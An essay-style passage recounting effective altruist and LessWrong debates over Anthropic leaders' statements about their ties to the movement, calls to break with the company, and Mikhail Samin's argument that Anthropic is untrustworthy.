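Buonanno also argued that Dario Amodei's guest post, his pledge and the shared house all dated from more than ten years earlier, when effective altruism was a very different community. He was right about the guest post and the pledge but not about the house, since Open Philanthropy had disclosed that arrangement only eight years earlier. Other ties were current, such as Zach Robinson's place on the Trust and Holden Karnofsky's new job.

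Buonanno illustrated how people can leave a movement behind by imagining a Catholic who founds a company with money from Catholic investors and hires some Catholics. If the founder lost his faith, he could honestly say ten years later that neither he nor his company was Catholic. This is a good defence of Daniela Amodei's statement about her own identity, but it works less well for the company as a whole. If a bishop helped to choose the directors, it would be odd for someone there to describe the connection as having met some Catholics at work.

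Lukas Gloor, another commenter, replied that he did not mind people changing what they identify as, but objected to clumsy attempts to play down a past association. He said such attempts would have annoyed him equally if the association had been with something other than effective altruism. Others thought that anyone who had stopped being an effective altruist should at least say that they used to be one. However, neither Amodei sibling is known to have used the label for themselves, so nobody has established that either of them used to be one.

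### Forty-four words

Buonanno pointed out that the whole dispute was about 44 quoted words, 24 from Amodei and 20 from Askell. Another commenter, who admitted they had been excited to be angry, concluded that the post did not show the pattern promised in its title. People often express themselves badly in interviews, and Wired had not printed the question.

Askell gave a similar explanation on Twitter in January 2026, and Gloor copied it into the discussion. She said that her statement "was (and is) true", that it came from a much longer and better explanation, and that she did not control how much the magazine used. She added that many effective altruists understood very little about how the media work. Her account is plausible, since reporters usually print a small part of what people tell them, but it would be more convincing if she had also published the longer explanation.

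Two remarks in one article are thin evidence of a company policy. But burner2's guess that Anthropic had decided to distance itself from the movement looks more plausible now, because The New Yorker later described the press officer's alarm at Evan Hubinger's T-shirt.

### Reasons to refuse a label

Some defenders thought any sensible company would have avoided the effective altruist label. One wrote that a company that happens to be full of Mormons is very different from one that calls itself a Mormon company, and that the public mostly goes by what a company calls itself. A private company has obligations to its shareholders and can't easily follow a movement wherever its reasoning leads.

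A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, an EA Forum post about people who call themselves merely "EA-adjacent", guessed that many individual effective altruists avoid the EA label mainly so that others will see them as judging the issues for themselves. The commenter's analogy was that people discount a prediction that the New York Yankees will win the World Series when it comes from a self-declared Yankees fan.

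Both arguments justify declining the label, but not giving a false impression of the ties. Another participant asked the commenter who had compared Anthropic to a Mormon company whether he was recommending that executives avoid the question without lying. The commenter answered, "Sort of." He thought Amodei should ideally have been clear about her own relationship with the movement and then changed the subject.

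One effective altruist suggested she could have said that her husband was prominent in the movement, but that her own involvement was limited to donating part of her income to effective charities. Only she knows whether this would have been true, but it would have distanced her from the movement without suggesting that she knew little about it.

Participants also disagreed about whether evasive answers about the movement protect anybody. One of the most popular comments held that almost nobody cares about effective altruism except its members and some critics acting in bad faith, and that evasive answers only help those critics. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that many people in Silicon Valley's AI companies had a bad impression of the movement, partly because of FTX and the attempt to remove Altman. The events of 2026 support both views. The Trump administration's attacks showed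 that the association could hurt, but refusing the label did not protect the siblings, because the White House memo listed their ties anyway.

### True statements that mislead

Nick Laing, one of Amodei's harshest critics in the discussion, called her statement that she was "not the expert" a lie. He wrote that she was married to a co-founder of GiveWell and would probably beat him easily in a quiz on effective altruism. Another commenter objected that even clever, successful people don't become experts by marrying one.

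They were arguing about whether the sentence was false, but a true sentence can also mislead. Suppose a customer asks whether a coat is expensive, and the shop assistant replies that it is not the most expensive one in the shop. If it is the second most expensive, the reply is true but misleads the customer. "Not the expert" can mislead in the same way, because a reader who knows nothing about the speaker will probably assume that she knows little.

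Burner2 said that someone who read only Askell's remark might imagine that Anthropic was like Google, where an employee occasionally meets an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Buonanno answered that nobody who read the whole article would think so, since it mentioned Karnofsky and the early investors. Burner2 replied that the reporter had supplied those facts, so they did not show that Anthropic had been open. Both are right, because Buonanno was describing the impression the whole article left, and burner2 was judging the people it quoted.

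A commenter called Jason was surprised that the interview had surprised others. He thought nearly every executive of a company then worth $61.5 billion would talk like this, so the interview gave him no reason to revise his opinion. Whether he should have revised it depends on how an unusually honest executive would have answered. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders are unusually honest and that they are ordinary executives, 90% of whom would be evasive. If 80% of unusually honest executives would also be evasive, the interview lowers the chance that Anthropic's leaders are unusually honest from 50% to 47%. If only 20% would be, the chance falls to 18%. This shows why people who expected honest leaders to speak openly were more disappointed than Jason.

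Jason also warned against assuming that effective altruism helps people resist the temptations of money and power, since several effective altruists took part in the FTX fraud. He compared its protection to that of a flu vaccine rather than a measles vaccine, because it is worth having but fails too often for people to stop thinking about the danger. He thought a philosophy designed to resist corruption would rely less on calculating consequences, because powerful people can too easily deceive themselves with such calculations.

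Gloor was more hopeful. He wondered what could protect people if devotion to a greater cause and constant warnings about bias could not, and he thought FTX would probably have gone very differently under a more honest leader. If leaders' characters matter as much as Gloor believes, small signs of evasiveness deserve attention. On Jason's view, people should rely less on anyone's character and more on outside checks.

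### The wedding website

Laing also quoted the line about effective altruism from the couple's 2017 wedding website. David Mathers agreed with everything Laing had said, but warned that ordinary people would find it obsessive and rather mean to compare someone's wedding page with her company's publicity. Ben West, who had recruited for leadership posts in the movement, called the comparison a low blow. He said quite a few people had turned down such posts because they did not want their personal lives criticised on the EA Forum.

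Others replied that the critics were objecting to a public statement that seemed to conflict with what Amodei had said elsewhere, not to her marriage. Jason argued that people with great power over others can expect less privacy on matters of public interest, and that a website open to anyone, with an audience in the hundreds, was never very private.

The case for citing the page is stronger, as long as people use it only as evidence of her views in 2017, because there is hardly any other public evidence of them. West's worry is still reasonable, because a community that searches its leaders' wedding pages will probably attract fewer leaders, and perhaps not the best ones.

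### Credit for the community's help

West's main complaint was different, and his comment scored higher than any other in the discussion. He compared the movement's money, recruits and institutions to a commons, or shared resource. He argued that if those who benefit do not say so, others will underestimate how useful it is and support it less in future. He hoped Anthropic's leaders would explain, perhaps in the comments, what they did and did not get from effective altruism, but none of the co-founders did so there.

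Marcus Abramovitch argued that people who hide their connection to effective altruism each avoid a small risk of embarrassment but can together harm everyone who still uses the name. If respected people hide their ties and disgraced people cannot, the public mostly hears about the disgraced ones. He thought the FTX fraud and this cautious reaction to it had both damaged the movement's reputation.

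Buonanno answered that Anthropic had given a lot back: its early investors had made a great deal of money on paper, its founders had promised to give away most of their equity, and its staff published research on AI safety. West agreed, saying he had not meant to suggest that Anthropic contributed nothing. But large donations don't fully answer his complaint. Even if an Anthropic employee gives a charity $1 million, a student deciding whether to attend an effective altruist conference still does not learn that such conferences helped to staff one of the world's leading AI companies.

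The pseudonymous Anthropic employee in the discussion largely agreed with West. They found the Wired quotations quite misleading on their own and would not have said the same things, but they also thought many comments were uncharitable towards people whom a journalist might quote out of context. They pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists, but thought the community had helped the company substantially overall.

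### A milder reception in 2026

Effective altruists reacted more mildly to Daniela Amodei's comparison of effective altruism with political ideology in Time. In March 2026, a forum user compared it with her earlier answer to Wired and called the change notable. One reader thought the new answer was reputation management after FTX and that her position had not changed. Another thought she could reasonably be read as saying that she agreed with effective altruism in the ordinary sense of the words but did not belong to the community, and considered this clearly better than the Wired answer.

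A third suggested that people had laughed at the earlier answer too much for her to repeat it. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic changed the answer for this reason. Only a handful of people took part in this exchange, but their reaction fits what burner2 and Gloor had said a year earlier, since neither had asked her to adopt the label, and the accusations of lying did not return.

### Calls to break with Anthropic

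Some effective altruists welcomed the distance and wanted more of it. Greg Colbourn argued in the March 2025 discussion that the movement should distance itself from Anthropic, because the company was pushing AI forward and Dario Amodei had spoken of racing China and of AI that improves itself. He wanted the movement's organisations to exclude Anthropic from EA Global and 80,000 Hours' job board, stop doing research with it, and protest against it. David Manheim replied that it makes no sense to ask such a varied movement for official pronouncements. Colbourn answered that its main organisations could act without them.

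In *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, a student who worried that Claude would take the programming jobs asked why effective altruists were friendly with a company that accelerates AI and why they weren't publicly shaming AI researchers every day. Someone replied that many in the movement believe Anthropic is less likely than its competitors to kill everyone. The reply also described a "perhaps healthy" split between people who want to work on safety with the companies and people who want to fight them.

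One EA Forum post argued that supporting Anthropic had been a mistake from the start. Its author wrote that Dario Amodei, while at OpenAI, had insisted on scaling up language models as fast as possible and wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, when top university labs considered ten a luxury. Amodei and several future Anthropic co-founders also published research that drew competitors' attention to the benefits of scale. The author guessed that OpenAI had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, largely because of Amodei's circle, and that no later safety work could make up for this.

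The author admitted that the post was not a balanced analysis. The guess is also hard to test, because Google had invented the underlying technology and might have scaled it up anyway, though its leaders were slow to invest until ChatGPT alarmed them. But if the guess is right, the founders could have sincerely shared all of effective altruism's worries about AI and still have made the danger worse.

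A boycott by the movement's organisations would probably not slow Anthropic much, because a company of several thousand people can recruit elsewhere. It could leave Anthropic with a staff less concerned about safety, since the applicants who worry most would stay away. But the company would also lose some of its reputation as the responsible choice, which probably matters more to it than the recruits. West guessed that Amodei and Askell would be sad if 80,000 Hours told people not to work at Anthropic. If so, they valued the movement's help more than their remarks suggested.

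Other effective altruists preferred that Anthropic keep its public distance. One wrote that he would be far more nervous if Anthropic tried to tie its reputation to the movement, since the company could easily have a scandal of its own. After FTX, effective altruists have good reason to fear depending on another very rich company's reputation.

### Samin's case on LessWrong

On 28 November 2025 the LessWrong writer Mikhail Samin published a post arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He accused its leaders of breaking or quietly weakening promises about safety, lobbying against strong regulation, and having departing employees sign secret agreements not to criticise the company. He was not concerned with whether they admitted to knowing effective altruists.

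Samin's central example was a promise Dario Amodei reportedly made in private that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, believed this was a commitment, as did the pseudonymous writer Gwern and, according to Samin, Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive who later pleaded guilty to fraud. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

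Several listeners could have misunderstood Amodei, or he could have changed his mind as the competition changed. A LessWrong user whom Samin quoted thought that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising money to build a dangerous technology and let a major investor believe something untrue. The evidence is mostly people's memories of private conversations, but Moskovitz and Gwern remembered much the same thing, so Amodei probably at least gave that impression.

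Samin also described Anthropic's culture as broadly effective altruist. He argued that its leaders are under strong pressure to appear to share those values in order to keep talented and loyal staff, and he thought it very unclear what they would do when it mattered most. Burner2 had accused Anthropic of hiding its effective altruism from the public, whereas Samin suspected its leaders of exaggerating theirs to employees. They could both be right, since reporters and safety researchers want to hear different things from the company.

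This claim is difficult to test. If the leaders do what their most worried employees want, they may be sincere or may be responding to pressure. The best evidence would come from decisions that most employees could not see, such as private lobbying. Samin said that internal pressure was the only reason the company had behaved better than its competitors. He cited some such decisions, including Anthropic's efforts to weaken SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. An Anthropic employee disputed his account of the bill in the comments, writing that the company had proposed turning a strong bill that could not pass into a weaker one that could, and that the governor vetoed it anyway.

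The same employee said that he had non-public information that supported a very different conclusion, that some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before, and that he had written down what would make him resign in protest. Readers could not check the non-public information. Samin had presented someone's recollection of a conversation as a direct quotation from an Anthropic employee, and he later removed it and apologised.

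One critic, who had about two-thirds of their wealth in OpenAI shares, thought Samin's evidence was worth collecting but the conclusion was too vague. The critic objected that "untrustworthy" could mean less honest than other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general, and that Samin had not clearly separated broken promises from changes of mind. Another reader found a coordinated deception extremely implausible because Anthropic employs many of the kind of people who had left OpenAI in protest. That makes a conspiracy unlikely, but leaders and staff could still talk themselves into a series of small retreats without anyone intending to deceive.

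Another reply questioned whether honesty was the main problem. Its author thought many employees trusted Anthropic's leaders too much, but he worried more that those leaders took the danger of misaligned AI less seriously than he did. Even if they were perfectly honest, he thought, they would be much more likely than he would to keep building more powerful models after seeing ambiguous evidence that one was dangerous.

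Several readers traced the disagreement to how likely people think it is that AI will kill everyone. On this account, Anthropic has shown that a leading company can also be relatively careful, which matters if the chance is low but matters little beside the competition Anthropic has encouraged if the chance is high. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asked someone who preferred Anthropic to OpenAI what difference it makes which company's AI kills everyone.

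A frank statement from the Amodeis about their history with effective altruism would have addressed most of burner2's complaint but little of Samin's. Some rationalists see the movement's influence on Anthropic as part of the problem. One LessWrong critic grouped Dario Amodei with people around Open Philanthropy who, in his view, expect AI to vastly surpass humans but refuse to plan for dangers they cannot already observe. Amodei had expressed a preference for observable problems in 2022. The critic saw this as a way of ignoring the most important risks, because some of them may appear only when AI systems are too powerful to control.
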